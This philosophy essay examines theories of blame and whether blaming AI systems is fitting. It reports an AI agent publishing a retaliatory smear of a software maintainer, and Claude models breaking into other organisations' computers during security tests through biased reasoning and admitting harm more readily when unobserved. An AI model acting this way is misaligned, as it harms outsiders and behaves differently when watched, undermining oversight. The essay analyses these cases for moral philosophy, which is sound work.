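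Fricker (2025), in *Minimalist Blame*, tries to repair the account by adding as little as possible. She imagines a woman reading while standing on a crowded bus. The woman notices another passenger keep a seat that someone else plainly needs, registers the fault and goes back to her book. Fricker says the woman has judged the passenger blameworthy without blaming them. On this view, blame is a judgement that finds fault with someone and carries an active accusation. This explains why "I'm not blaming you, but you were selfish" seldom convinces anyone, since saying it already makes the accusation. It is harder to say what makes an accusation active when the blamer keeps it to themselves.

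R. Jay Wallace holds that blame requires emotion. On his account, one can hold a person responsible merely by judging that resentment, indignation or guilt would be appropriate, but to blame the person one must feel one of these emotions. *How Not to Defend Moral Blame* defines resentment as anger at a perceived moral wrong to oneself, and indignation as anger at a perceived moral wrong to someone else. Other philosophers add contempt or disappointment to the list. Including disappointment departs somewhat from Strawson, because *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* classes disappointment as an objective attitude.

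The argument for an emotional account is that without emotion blamers would be what Watson calls "moral clerks", who record other people's faults from outside. Wallace also answers Hieronymi by saying that the emotion changes what the judgement expresses. The criminal and the outsider share a belief about the accomplice, but only one of them blames, seemingly because they feel differently about it. George Sher's example of the emperor Nero is a hard case for this account, because we can blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling much. Wallace replies that without the emotion we only judge him blameworthy.

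Resentment also involves a thought about the person resented, and philosophers disagree about what that thought is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares three proposals. For Peter Graham, it is that the person has violated a moral requirement of respect. For Jada Strabbing, it is that the person showed too little goodwill and could have shown more. Gideon Rosen includes the thought that the person deserves to suffer for what they did, and infers that resentment doesn't fit anyone who was unable to recognise and respond to the moral reasons against doing it. If the programmer grew up somewhere that taught them to answer every slight with public humiliation, and never had a chance to learn otherwise, the maintainer's resentment may still fit on Graham's proposal but may not on Rosen's or Strabbing's.

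### A changed relationship, or a wish about the past

T. M. Scanlon and Sher both look for an account on which blame involves more than a judgement but doesn't depend on anger. For Scanlon, the blamer judges that a person's conduct shows attitudes that damage that person's relations with others, and then revises their own attitudes and intentions toward the person to match. The maintainer might stop trusting the programmer's word, drop a plan to work with them and no longer take pleasure in their successes. This view has the advantage of explaining why a friend and a stranger blame someone differently for the same lie, since they have different relationships with the liar to revise.

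Wallace complained that Scanlon "leaves the blame out of blame", because one can adjust a relationship without any reproach. Susan Wolf's counterexample is a hot-headed but loving family whose members can blame one another without thinking that their relationships are damaged. Sher objected that the victim of a car theft usually has no relationship with the thief. Scanlon answered that all rational agents stand in a moral relationship to one another. This includes the thief, but a victim who never meant to trust strangers with the car has very little to revise in that relationship.

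Sher holds that blame combines a belief that someone acted badly with a desire that they had not, and that this desire comes from a general commitment to morality. His account has the advantage of explaining both calm and angry blame, because a person with this belief and desire will tend to get angry, rebuke the wrongdoer and want an apology, but need not do any of these on a particular occasion.

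The hard case is a mother whose son has committed a crime. She believes that he did wrong and wishes, on moral grounds, that he hadn't, but Angela Smith points out that she may still not blame him. Requiring a stronger desire wouldn't solve the problem, because few people could wish it more strongly than she does. Hieronymi makes a similar criticism, doubting that a commitment to morality has to bring hostility or reproach with it, and the mother seems to have that commitment without either.

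### Protest and conversation

Smith thinks the mother is not protesting. In Smith's view, people blame someone when they change their attitudes toward that person, as Scanlon describes, to protest how that person has treated them or others. The protest can be angry or quiet. This view explains well how blame subsides. If the programmer already reproaches themselves and is trying to change, the maintainer may see no reason to add more blame, because the smear no longer challenges how the maintainer deserves to be treated.

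People often keep blame to themselves, however, and it is unclear whether they can protest in silence. Coleen Macnamara compares unexpressed blame to an unsent email, which is still the kind of thing people write to communicate. Fricker accepts the comparison for blame but not for protest. A friend who agreed to join a march but then messages to say she will protest inwardly at home isn't protesting. Fricker also argues that people protest a deed but blame the person who did it. This argument seems weaker, since Smith could reply that blaming someone is protesting to them, or about them, because of the deed.

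Michael McKenna treats blame as a move in a conversation. Brink and Nelkin (2024), in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, retell his example. Leslie tells a prejudiced joke, Daphne responds with blame, and Leslie then explains herself, apologises and asks for forgiveness. In McKenna's view, Leslie's joke already has a meaning that others can respond to, much as they would to a remark, and Daphne's behaviour counts as blame because of its place in the exchange. Daphne can blame Leslie by expressing indignation, or by not inviting her to a lunch Leslie expected to attend. The account explains how such different acts can all be blame. It also helps explain why people worry about blaming unfairly, because a hostile reply can hurt someone in a way that a private thought does not.

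Brink and Nelkin object that Daphne could also respond by sincerely asking whether Leslie knew what the joke implied, which is a natural move in the conversation but isn't blame. McKenna does require a blamer to believe that the other person has done wrong, but Brink and Nelkin think that even a doubtful Daphne could meet this condition. They also object to McKenna's view that private blame derives from the spoken kind. Blaming apparently doesn't depend on communication as promising does, since people sometimes discover that they have blamed their parents for years, but it would be strange to discover that they had been promising them something for years.

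### What blame is for

Some philosophers have concluded that these cases have no single state of mind in common, and that we should identify blame by what it does. Fricker reaches a related view because blame varies so much. People blame themselves, goalkeepers and the weather. Some want revenge when they blame, and some feel no emotion at all. She doubts that any definition covers everything people call blame, so she looks for the form that does the most good and treats it as the standard.

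Fricker takes her example of blame from Jane Austen's *Emma*. At a picnic Emma makes a cruel joke about Miss Bates, an old friend of the family, and Mr Knightley later rebukes her. Emma blushes, tries to laugh it off and says that Miss Bates probably didn't understand. Knightley tells her that she did. He concedes that Miss Bates is sometimes ridiculous, but points out that she is poor and likely to become poorer, and that others will treat her as Emma does. By the end Emma sees what she did and is miserable about it. For Fricker, the point of blame is to bring a wrongdoer to this kind of remorseful understanding. Other philosophers think that blame enforces norms, or that it signals the blamer's own moral commitments to other people.

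Brink and Nelkin test functional theories of blame by supposing that blame did not work. Some educators already believe that children learn moral norms better without it. If research showed that blame never led to remorse, we would say that it had failed, not that nobody had ever blamed anyone. A functional theorist could reply that a worn brake is still a brake when it no longer stops the car. But a brake gets its function from the engineers who designed it. Since nobody designed blame, the theorist would have to explain where its function comes from, perhaps from what it did for earlier communities.

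In *The point of blaming AI systems*, Altehenger and Menges separate the claim that blame has valuable functions from the claim that those functions define it, and they rely only on the first. The distinction matters because things other than blame can serve the same functions. For example, a speed camera changes how people drive without blaming them.

### Two kinds of responsibility

Some of these philosophers may be describing different things. In 1990 Wolf criticised theories that hold people responsible for whatever expresses their real selves, meaning roughly their values. She argued that if a traumatic childhood gave someone those values, acting on them supports only a superficial kind of responsibility. Watson replied in 1996 that there are two kinds of responsibility, and that neither is superficial.

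He called one of them attributability. An action is attributable to a person when it shows where they stand on questions of value. The other is accountability, which concerns what people may demand of one another and how they may respond when someone falls short. Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* summarizes this as the idea that a person is accountable for an action if it is fair to impose sanctions on them for it.

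The programmer described earlier grew up learning to answer slights with humiliation. Their smear expresses what they value, and it is accurate to call it vindictive. But whether it is fair to make them suffer for it depends partly on how hard it was for them to learn better. Watson thought that a squalid upbringing might soften the blame that goes with accountability without making the description of the person less true. Someone can also be open to criticism where nobody has a right to demand anything of them. For example, a novelist who wastes a great talent falls short of a standard, even though readers had no right to demand more books.

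"The programmer is to blame" can express personal blame in two ways. A speaker may mean that the smear reveals something bad about the programmer, or that the programmer failed to meet a legitimate demand and now has to answer for it. Smart's grading is close to the first, while Wallace and McKenna are mainly concerned with the second. This distinction removes some of the conflict between their accounts, but Hieronymi and Wallace still disagree about the same episodes of blame. Some philosophers reject Watson's division and think that a single notion of responsibility underlies both.

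### Blaming the dead

People often blame the dead, who cannot answer, reform or feel remorse. Brink and Nelkin mention Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. Hieronymi and Sher can easily allow for such blame. The judgement Hieronymi describes is about Chamberlain's will and requires nothing of him now, and the desire Sher describes is about the past. Wallace can allow for it when people feel real indignation, which they do more often towards Chamberlain than towards Nero.

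Scanlon's account covers blame of some dead people. A daughter who discovers that her late father had a secret second family may take down his photograph and stop visiting his grave, which looks like revising their relationship. It is much less clear how anyone could revise their relationship with Nero. Smith might say that blaming Chamberlain means protesting against an attitude that living people could still share. If blame serves to influence bystanders, blaming him might also warn current leaders, but it can't make him feel remorse.

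McKenna has the most trouble explaining blame of the dead, because the dead cannot reply. He treats such cases as derived from ordinary blame. He grants that private blame is more common than spoken blame, but holds that spoken blame explains it. Brink and Nelkin doubt this, partly because silent and distant blame is such a large part of people's lives. McKenna could perhaps say that a target must have been able to take part in moral conversation when they acted, but need not be able to when someone blames them. Chamberlain would meet that condition, but a newborn baby would not. The condition still excludes anything that never could have replied.

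### Blaming without anger

Fricker argues that judges and jurors have to blame people without emotion to do their jobs. Her second example may persuade readers who doubt that judges and jurors really blame the people they convict. A woman reads that the king of a distant country has been profiteering and that its institutions have decayed as a result, while the prime minister did little to stop him. She has no strong feelings about it, but when someone asks which of the two she blames, she says, "Oh, I blame the King," and explains that the prime minister lacked the power to stop him.

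The example could be clearer. One could also ask "Which of them do you blame?" about frost and drought after a bad harvest, and the woman's answer compares how much power each of the two had over the outcome. She may be picking out a cause and adding that the cause was a corrupt man. A better example would be someone whose anger at a friend's betrayal faded years ago but who still holds it against the friend. Wallace would have to say either that this person has stopped blaming the friend, which seems wrong, or that an emotion can persist without being felt. The second answer is plausible, since people can be afraid of flying for years without constantly feeling the fear.

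Brink and Nelkin's account covers both blaming the dead and blaming calmly. They think the core of blame is an aversive attitude toward someone, based on the belief that the person is blameworthy. The attitude can be as mild as the dismay a reader feels at Edward Casaubon, the self-absorbed scholar in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, but it can't be indifference. Blamers are also disposed to do the other things people associate with blame, such as rebuking someone or demanding an apology, if nothing prevents them. An employee who is afraid of a powerful boss may do none of these things and still blame the boss.

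Of the accounts discussed here, this one handles the full range of cases best, but the criminal's mother is a problem for it too. She believes her son is blameworthy and is dismayed by him, so she seems to have the core of blame. Brink and Nelkin suggest a second version, in which the core is a stance of "holding against" that doesn't reduce to a belief plus a feeling. This gives the right answer about the mother, who doesn't hold the crime against her son. But "holding it against him" is so close in meaning to "blaming him" that this version explains less.

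### What each account requires of its target

People can blame a target that lacks the features an account of blame requires, as long as they believe it has them or react as though it did. The table below therefore covers what a target needs for blame to be fitting, except in the row on functions, which covers whether blame can serve its function. Unless otherwise noted, the target must meet the requirements at the time of the act.

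| Account | What it is to blame someone | What the target must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement (Hieronymi, Zimmerman) | To judge that they showed ill will, or that there is a mark against them | It has a will that can be good or ill toward others, and its conduct expresses that will |
| Emotion (Wallace) | To feel resentment, indignation or guilt over what they did | Others can fairly demand moral regard from it, which on Rosen's view of resentment requires an ability to recognise and respond to moral reasons |
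| Changed relationship (Scanlon) | To judge that they have damaged relations with others, and to revise one's attitudes to match | It is a party to relationships, if only the one that holds among all rational agents, and has attitudes that can damage them |
| Belief and desire (Sher) | To believe that they acted badly and wish, out of a commitment to morality, that they had not | It makes decisions and could have moral reasons for making them differently |
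| Protest (Smith) | To change one's attitudes toward them as a protest | Its conduct can express an attitude that challenges someone's moral standing |
| Conversation (McKenna) | To respond to the moral meaning of their conduct | Its conduct has such a meaning, and it can understand a reply and give an account of itself |
| Function (Fricker and others) | To do something that serves blame's purpose | This depends on the purpose: it must be capable of remorse when blamed if the aim is remorse, but need have almost no particular features if the aim is to signal to bystanders |
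| Core attitude (Brink and Nelkin) | To have an aversive attitude based on a belief that they are blameworthy | It understood the relevant norms well enough, and had enough control over its situation, to have a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong |

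## Whether blame aimed at a machine is the same attitude

The homeowner who curses a piece of the asteroid every morning resents something that has no will. So the maintainer might resent an AI agent even if it could never merit resentment. Whether they resent it depends on what they feel, believe and do. If they know that a program wrote the article about them and are still furious with it, their attitude could be the one they would have had toward the programmer, or a different one expressed in the same words.

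### The argument that it is the same

One argument for sameness runs as follows:

1. Attitudes differ in kind because they present their objects differently. Resentment, for example, presents its object as having disregarded the person who resents it.
2. Some people who blame a machine see it as having disregarded them.
3. Therefore, some people who blame a machine resent it, even if they are mistaken about the machine.

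Resentment based on a mistake is still resentment, which supports the claim about how attitudes differ. For example, someone can resent a friend for a cruel remark that the friend never made.

Resentment takes more than seeing disregard in what someone did. A criminal who admires an accomplice's nerve sees the ill will in the crime and doesn't mind it. A resentful person is also hurt or angry, and inclined to do something about it, such as reproaching the wrongdoer. The argument therefore works only if some people feel and act this way toward machines. Some probably do, since people shout at machines and tell them off.

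Fiction raises a harder problem. In 1978 the philosopher Kendall Walton described a man called Charles, who watches a horror film in which green slime advances on the camera. His pulse races and he grips his chair, but Walton denied that Charles literally fears the slime, because Charles does not believe it endangers him. By the same reasoning, someone who takes a chatbot to be mindless can't literally resent it. The visitor on the glass floor of the tower is a counterexample, since they are plainly afraid even though they also believe they are safe. Perhaps the difference is that the visitor acts on their fear by edging back toward the wall, while Charles stays in his seat. If so, anger at a machine can be real resentment without the belief that the machine has a mind, as long as the anger affects what the person does in a similar way.

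There is plenty of evidence that people see machines as disregarding them, but it is hard to interpret. In *Rage Against the Machine* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the philosopher Elizabeth Cargile Williams describes a supermarket checkout machine that kept misreading the weight of items and locking until an attendant had checked for unpaid goods. Williams was "incensed" at the waste of time and at the doubt the machine cast on their moral character. The second complaint goes beyond annoyance at a slow machine, because it is about being regarded as a possible thief.

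Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, distinguishes agential anger from frustration. If a phone reports an error just as its owner is about to buy discounted running shoes, the owner may be angry only because the phone got in the way of a goal, which is frustration. Agential anger, which includes resentment and indignation, responds to someone's poor regard for others and brings an urge to retaliate. Tollon thinks agential anger at a phone would be absurd, although throwing the phone at a wall might bring relief. Someone who says that their car is refusing to start "on purpose" may feel agential anger, or may only be frustrated about being late for work.

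Some people believe outright that a machine has an inner life. Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, recalls an online guest at a workshop who mentioned having an AI boyfriend and grew hostile when the speakers doubted that current AI systems are conscious. To someone with that belief, a cold message from the AI could hurt as one from a person does, and there seems to be little reason to give that hurt a different name.

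Williams would resist this conclusion. Strawson contrasted the objective attitude with ordinary involvement in a relationship, and Williams proposes a stance between them for machines. People who take it appraise what a machine does and get somewhat involved, as they might with a work of art, but don't hold it fully responsible. Williams's reason is that ChatGPT can't reason with its users or help to shape the norms that bind them. That is relevant to whether resentment of ChatGPT is appropriate, but not to whether anyone feels it. The homeowner resents the piece of asteroid even though nobody can reason with it. The proposal is more plausible as a description of users who know that the machine can't reason and so expect less of it. They could be angry without demanding regard from it, and in Strawson's view resentment depends on that demand.

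The argument therefore holds for people who really think a machine has slighted them, but we can't tell from it whether a particular person who says "the AI is to blame" thinks this.

### Four rival readings

Someone who blames a machine may be assigning causal blame or reporting a fault in moral words. A person who says that a navigation app lied to them may mean only that it sent them the wrong way. Hikers call a path treacherous, and drivers say that a car let them down, without thinking that they were betrayed. Philosophers sometimes talk this way on purpose. In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) write of AI systems that decide and intend, but explain that they are only adopting what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means describing a system as if it had mental states because doing so is helpful.

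The speaker may also be pretending. Strawson wrote that if your attitude toward someone is wholly objective, you "can at most pretend to quarrel, or to reason, with him." A man who tells his robot vacuum cleaner that it ought to be ashamed of itself is probably pretending, like a theatre audience hissing the villain. People can usually drop a pretence when they choose, and it has little effect on what they do afterwards, so the audience doesn't wait outside to confront the actor.

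Other speakers are really angry but disown their anger: "I know it's only a program, but I could strangle it." As Tollon notes, people who decide that an emotion is unfitting don't necessarily stop feeling it. The emotion may well be real resentment, but whether it amounts to blame depends on one's account of blame. Hieronymi thinks that blame is a judgement, so on her view this speaker doesn't blame the program, because they don't judge that it showed ill will. The same follows from Brink and Nelkin's view, which bases blame on a belief that the target is blameworthy. If feeling resentment is enough for blame, however, the speaker does blame the program.

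Finally, people who blame a machine may be blaming the people behind it. Williams traces the checkout machine's behaviour to a company's wish to prevent theft, but finds it harder to trace ChatGPT's output to its creators, who don't directly determine it. *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* describes a person who takes a machine's insult as evidence of wider social failures and poor oversight by developers, not of malice in the program.

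But people who blame a machine can't all mean its makers. Wasserziehr warns that humanising AI systems makes it easier for their creators to dodge responsibility, and Galbraith's Salon commentary *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) has similar advice in its title. That advice would be pointless if everyone who blamed a machine already meant its makers.

### Telling them apart

These attitudes should change in different ways when the person learns more. The table shows what to expect of each.

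| What the speaker is doing | On hearing an excuse | On getting an answer or apology | On learning how the machine works | On learning that the makers were negligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blame of the machine | Softens if the excuse shows that the machine did not disregard anyone | Cares about it, and about whether it is sincere | Softens only if this removes the appearance of disregard | May blame the machine less, but still blames it |
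| Causal blame or fault report | Drops the fault report if nothing failed, whatever the machine's apparent intentions | Values it only as information | Describes the cause or fault more precisely | Still says that the machine caused the harm or failed |
| Pretence | Responds in whatever way suits the game | Enjoys it, sincere or not | Carries on or loses interest | Is likely to drop the game if the matter is serious |
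| Disowned anger | May stay angry despite accepting the excuse | May want one and feel foolish for wanting it | May stay angry for a while | May stay angry with the machine for a while |
| Blame of the makers | Asks whether it excuses the makers | Wants it from the makers | Asks which parts the makers chose | Says that these are the people they meant |

Excuses best show whether someone resents a machine or is only reporting a fault when they change the appearance of disregard or the appearance of a fault, but not both. Suppose an AI assistant deletes someone's photographs, and the owner later learns that a false virus warning had prompted it to delete some files to save the rest. The deletion was still an error, but it no longer looks contemptuous, so an owner who resented the assistant should soften, while one who was reporting a fault has no reason to. Now suppose instead that the assistant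 deleted the photographs to free up storage without asking, as its designers intended. Nothing failed by their standard, yet the owner may resent it more.

Asking a machine for an apology is weak evidence that someone blames it as they would blame a person, unless we know what they want from the apology. Anyone can get a chatbot to apologise, and a user may ask it "Why did you do that?" only to prevent a repeat. It is stronger evidence if someone still wants an apology after getting the photographs back.

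Explaining the mechanism is a less reliable test than it looks. If a neurologist described what went on in the programmer's brain, the maintainer might resent the smear as much as before, because the description doesn't show that the programmer meant no harm. Blame of a machine can also survive an explanation. Rebera and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that calculates that stopping for a pedestrian would cause a pile-up, and hits the pedestrian instead. The pedestrian may understand why the car did this and still object to being part of such a calculation. But the pedestrian could be objecting to the car, or to the people who built a car that makes such choices.

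Telling the pedestrian that the makers were negligent might help to show whether the pedestrian blames the machine or its makers. But if the pedestrian then blames the machine less, they may still have meant the machine at first, since people also blame a clerk less for lying when they learn that a manager ordered it. Blame that moves entirely to the makers is better evidence that the pedestrian meant them all along. The pedestrian may still have changed their mind, so it would help to ask beforehand whom they meant.

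Shambaugh's reply to MJ Rathbun sounds like personal blame, but he meant it mostly as a lesson for future agents, and the feelings he reported were amusement and fear. He seems to have been using moral language to train the agent, which is compatible with a wholly objective attitude.

### Whether the same functions make it the same act

Blaming a machine might also resemble blaming a person in what it achieves. Altehenger and Menges argue that blaming AI systems can do most of the useful things that blaming people does. They mean systems that represent how things are, have goals and act on both, and they assume that many existing systems do. They take no position on what blame is. Their principle is that people have a reason to blame something if blaming it would still serve enough of blame's valuable functions, though other reasons may outweigh this one.

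They set aside retribution because they doubt that harming the guilty is good in itself, and they don't see how blame could harm an AI system, which plausibly has no painful experiences. Changing the target's behaviour looks like a more promising purpose for blame. A system could pass complaints to a human supervisor who reprograms it, or learn directly from many examples of blame. In some ways it might respond better than people, who often fail to act on what they have learned or answer blame by blaming someone else.

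Blame also starts conversations about right and wrong. In 2024, Altehenger and Menges doubted that people could have such conversations with AI systems, because the systems of the time could not explain or justify their decisions. But people improve their own moral reasoning by talking to one another about the crimes of slaveholders and Nazis, who are dead and can't explain themselves either. People could likewise discuss a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians.

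Pedestrians could also protest against the car's priorities and insist that their safety matters, whether or not the car can understand them. Blaming the car would signal to bystanders which norms the pedestrians care about. Altehenger and Menges also imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A customer who blames the robot shows solidarity with the people it neglects.

The remaining function comes from Scanlon's idea that blamers revise their relationships. Altehenger and Menges adapt an example from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, in which the butler Stevens has a duty to take the utmost care with the staff plan. If he were careless, his employer might give the job to someone else. Similarly, if an AI system drew up the plan and began to neglect it to search the internet for deals, its users might stop relying on it and order a new one. They argue that it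 doesn't matter that Stevens is human, because people also revise their relationships with organisations and pets. For example, a donor might give less to Greenpeace after one of its activists injured two spectators by parachuting into a football stadium.

Altehenger and Menges consider the objection that AI systems may not be blameworthy. One common reason not to blame the innocent is that blame hurts them, and this reason doesn't apply if blame can't hurt an AI system. They accept that blaming the system could let a negligent company off too lightly, and that this may outweigh their reason for blaming the system. But they reply that sometimes no human is at fault, and that even when someone is, a victim may need support immediately, when the person at fault can't be reached.

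This is a good case for responding to what machines do, but a fault report would often work just as well. Users who replace the planning system treat it as they would a washing machine that tears clothes. A bug report can change a system's behaviour, and people can discuss or protest against a car's priorities by criticising its design. Signalling depends most on real feeling. Altehenger and Menges think blame is informative partly because it is nearly automatic and so hard to fake. A customer who calmly filed a report about the robot waiter would probably do less for the victims than one who was visibly angry, though that anger might be directed at the restaurant rather than the robot.

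A speed camera shares a function with blame without blaming anyone. Someone who defines blame by its function would have to say which function counts. If the function is signalling, people who denounce a robot waiter are blaming it in the full sense. If it is bringing a wrongdoer to remorse, which Fricker sees as the point of blame, a pedestrian who shouts at a car with no thought of making it sorry is doing something other than blaming it. Altehenger and Menges don't need to settle this, and they allow that blaming humans and blaming AI systems may differ in important ways.

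### What blame does for people whom machines harm

Blame also serves a purpose for the person who feels it. Tollon imagines bystanders who see a self-driving car injure someone and direct their anger at the driver, then discover there isn't one. If nobody thinks the car is a fitting target either, their anger is left without a target. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm for which nobody is justifiably responsible. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon consider the significance of the reactive attitudes a key question in the debate about these gaps.

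Tollon argues that current AI systems are exempt from blame, much like small children, and that they don't undermine people's practices of holding one another responsible. But Tollon thinks the anger that remains matters for society even if it reveals no responsibility gap in the strict sense. One possible remedy, suggested by the philosopher Daniel Tigard, is to build systems that give simple answers when users ask why they did something. Such answers might satisfy people psychologically without meeting any moral demand. Tollon warns that companies could use them to gloss over ethical problems in their designs.

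Rebera (2024) argues in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* that people make sense of a harm partly by sustaining or withdrawing their resentment as they learn what someone did, why they did it and what sort of person they are. AI agents can disrupt this process, and the victim may then suffer what Rebera calls hermeneutic harm in addition to the original injury. Rebera and colleagues later defined hermeneutic harm as the distress people suffer when they go for a long time without being able to make sense of something that has happened to them.

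Rebera and colleagues argue that people make sense of an event by reconciling what they think happened with what they expect of the world, and that they may have to revise either. If nobody caused the harm, calling it bad luck can be enough, even though that explains very little. If someone did cause it, people want to know the motive. They cite Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered under apartheid. She told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

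This suggests why a smear by an AI agent may be harder to come to terms with than an asteroid strike or a smear by a malicious programmer. The homeowner can put the asteroid strike down to bad luck, and the maintainer can try to find out why the programmer attacked them. The agent's article contained accusations and reasons, so bad luck seems the wrong description, but the agent may have had no motive.

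In one example from Rebera and colleagues, a bank's AI system rejects a business owner's loan application, and the bank explains the decision by sending her a huge data file that she can't understand. In another version, a bank manager meets her, explains the reasons clearly and answers her objections with respect. She may come to terms with the decision even if she disagrees with it, partly because the manager has treated her as someone who matters. Some people who demand an answer from a machine may want this kind of acknowledgement, which suggests that they are doing more than reporting a fault.

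The bank and self-driving car examples are invented, however. Rebera and colleagues mention Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian whom a self-driving test car killed in Arizona in 2018, but their real examples of people struggling to make sense of a harm, such as Mhlauli, all involve harm done by other people. It is reasonable to guess that victims of machines will react similarly. But if most of them can accept "the machine went wrong" as an explanation, much as they accept bad luck, few will suffer hermeneutic harm.

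### Reckless models

In September 2026 Anthropic described some of its Claude AI models as reckless. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined cases in which the models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic defined recklessness as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. It also found biased reasoning, with the models interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing.

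Calling a person reckless is usually a moral criticism. It means that the person knew of a serious risk, or didn't care whether there was one, and went ahead. Anthropic also seems to have rejected an excuse when it changed its mind about the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the simulation. By September it thought that this belief came partly from biased reasoning. Researchers had rerun one model from points in the original record, with clearer signs that the systems were real, and it generally carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped during the original incident once it realised that the systems were real. Anthropic judged that model's concern for real-world effects more favourably, though reruns suggested that it may have stopped by luck.

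But engineers make similar distinctions about devices that nobody would blame. If a thermostat overheats a room, they check whether a draught caused a false reading or whether the thermostat fails to respond to correct readings. Anthropic's definition describes a tendency, as "brittle" does, and its researchers measured how strong the tendency was. In a simulated test based on the most serious incident, the model involved was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The researchers searched the model's training for causes and found that further training on how to respect boundaries reduced biased reasoning. They also asked the models about their actions, but treated the replies as evidence to check. One model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

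This is how people behave when they take the objective attitude. Even the assessment's most demanding sentence, "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail", is compatible with that attitude, since drivers also expect a handbrake to hold when the footbrake fails. The judgement seems to be a fault report that uses a moral standard. Engineers judge a brake by whether it stops the car, and Anthropic judges its models partly by whether they avoid harming outsiders. "Reckless" is a natural word for a model that falls short of that standard. Calling a model reckless is moral criticism in Smart's sense, because it grades conduct as bad, but it needn't involve resentment or a demand that the model answer for what it did.

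Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, cited a failure of operational security as well as problems with the models, and the September assessment accepted that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic has reasons to prefer each explanation. A configuration error does less damage to its product's reputation, while talk of reckless models can draw attention away from the people who trained them. Someone at an organisation that the models broke into could also call the models reckless, meaning either to blame them personally or to say that Anthropic was reckless to run the tests as it did.

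## What a machine would need for the blame to be correct

People who resent MJ Rathbun for the article about Shambaugh may be right to, or they may be making the same mistake as a homeowner who resents a rock, depending on what the agent was like when it published the article. Philosophers have proposed several things it would need for the blame to be correct: a will that its conduct could express, consciousness, an understanding of right and wrong, and an ability to answer for itself and to feel or respond to blame.

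Causing harm is not enough to make a machine blameworthy. Some writers on robot ethics use a behaviourist conception of moral agency, on which anything is a moral agent if what it does has effects that people can judge right or wrong. Ho, in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, adopts this conception for the sake of argument but notes that it seems to turn natural events into moral agents, which would include the asteroid. Ho also says that a robot that saw a girl drowning and did nothing would be morally faulty, even if it couldn't think about reasons. That sounds like a fault report that applies a moral standard, as when Anthropic called its models reckless. Acting without human help isn't enough for moral agency either, because tornadoes also do that, as Véliz (2021) points out in *Moral zombies*.

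### A bad will

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, think a machine can be blameworthy without any feelings. They compare two taxi drivers. Travis, a human, cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying traffic rules usually pays, but that breaking them can pay better when nobody is watching. One night he comes across a man lying in a narrow lane. He can't drive around the man, turning back would take time, and his passengers are deep in conversation, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi, has the same goal, has learned the same lessons and does the same thing in the same situation.

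Travis is plainly ruthless. If his indifference to the man makes him blameworthy, then Tesber's should make it blameworthy too, unless "indifference" is only a metaphor when people apply it to a machine. To show that it isn't, Altehenger and colleagues use a theory from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, on which to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, meaning for its own sake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

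1. A being is blameworthy for what it does if the explanation is that it intrinsically desires something wrong or bad, or that it lacks an intrinsic desire for something right or good.
2. AI systems can have intrinsic desires.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
4. The lack of this desire explains why Tesber ran the man over.
5. Therefore, Tesber is blameworthy for running him over.

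They mean "blameworthy" in Watson's attributability sense: it is fitting to judge Tesber ruthless and disapprove of what it did. They don't claim that anyone should be angry with Tesber, or that it deserves punishment or owes anybody an explanation.

The argument depends on a theory of desire that machines can satisfy, and Altehenger and colleagues consider four. On the simplest, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Tesber is disposed to do what it believes will bring profit. Denying that Tesber has beliefs because it can't put them into words would also mean denying them to babies and to adults who have lost the power of speech. On the second theory, a desire is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour. Animals' states get their functions from evolution and learning, and a machine's could get theirs from design.

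Arpaly and Schroeder hold a third theory, which ties desire to reward. When Louis steps correctly while dancing with Ella, she smiles, and his brain strengthens the connection between what he saw and how he moved. On this theory, for Louis to want people to smile at him is for his learning system to treat smiles as rewards. Many AI systems also learn from rewards. The fourth theory, that desires are dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure, is the least favourable to machines. But Altehenger and colleagues reply that nobody knows which physical or functional properties are sufficient for feeling, so we can't rule out that AI systems have them.

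These theories may have different implications for MJ Rathbun. Developers use rewards to train the language models behind such agents, but they normally stop updating a model's parameters before releasing it. The agent therefore probably had no reward system operating while it was writing about Shambaugh. The reward theory identifies a desire with the reward system itself rather than with any lasting effect of training, so it seems to imply that the agent had no desires.

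The agent does better on the simplest theory. Everything it did between searching Shambaugh's record and publicising the article looks like a step towards one end. But a desire is a lasting disposition, and a single episode is weak evidence of one. It would help to know whether the agent would have found another way to retaliate if its website had been down. The operator also ran it on models from several companies in turn, so one model's disposition could have disappeared at the next switch, unless the agent's own files preserved it. The Claude model that was usually willing to do severe harm in Anthropic's simulated test showed a stable tendency, which is better evidence of a desire, but such a tendency could instead come from a defect in reasoning.

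### Explaining an action by a missing desire

The asteroid has no desire to avoid houses, but nobody would explain its path that way. An absence explains an event only if the missing thing could easily have been present and would then have made a difference. Arpaly and Schroeder give a pair of examples. "The crops failed because the rains did not arrive" is a good explanation, because it could easily have rained. Saying that the crops failed because no aliens came and made every living thing immortal is a bad explanation. The crops would have survived if aliens had done this, but it could not easily have happened.

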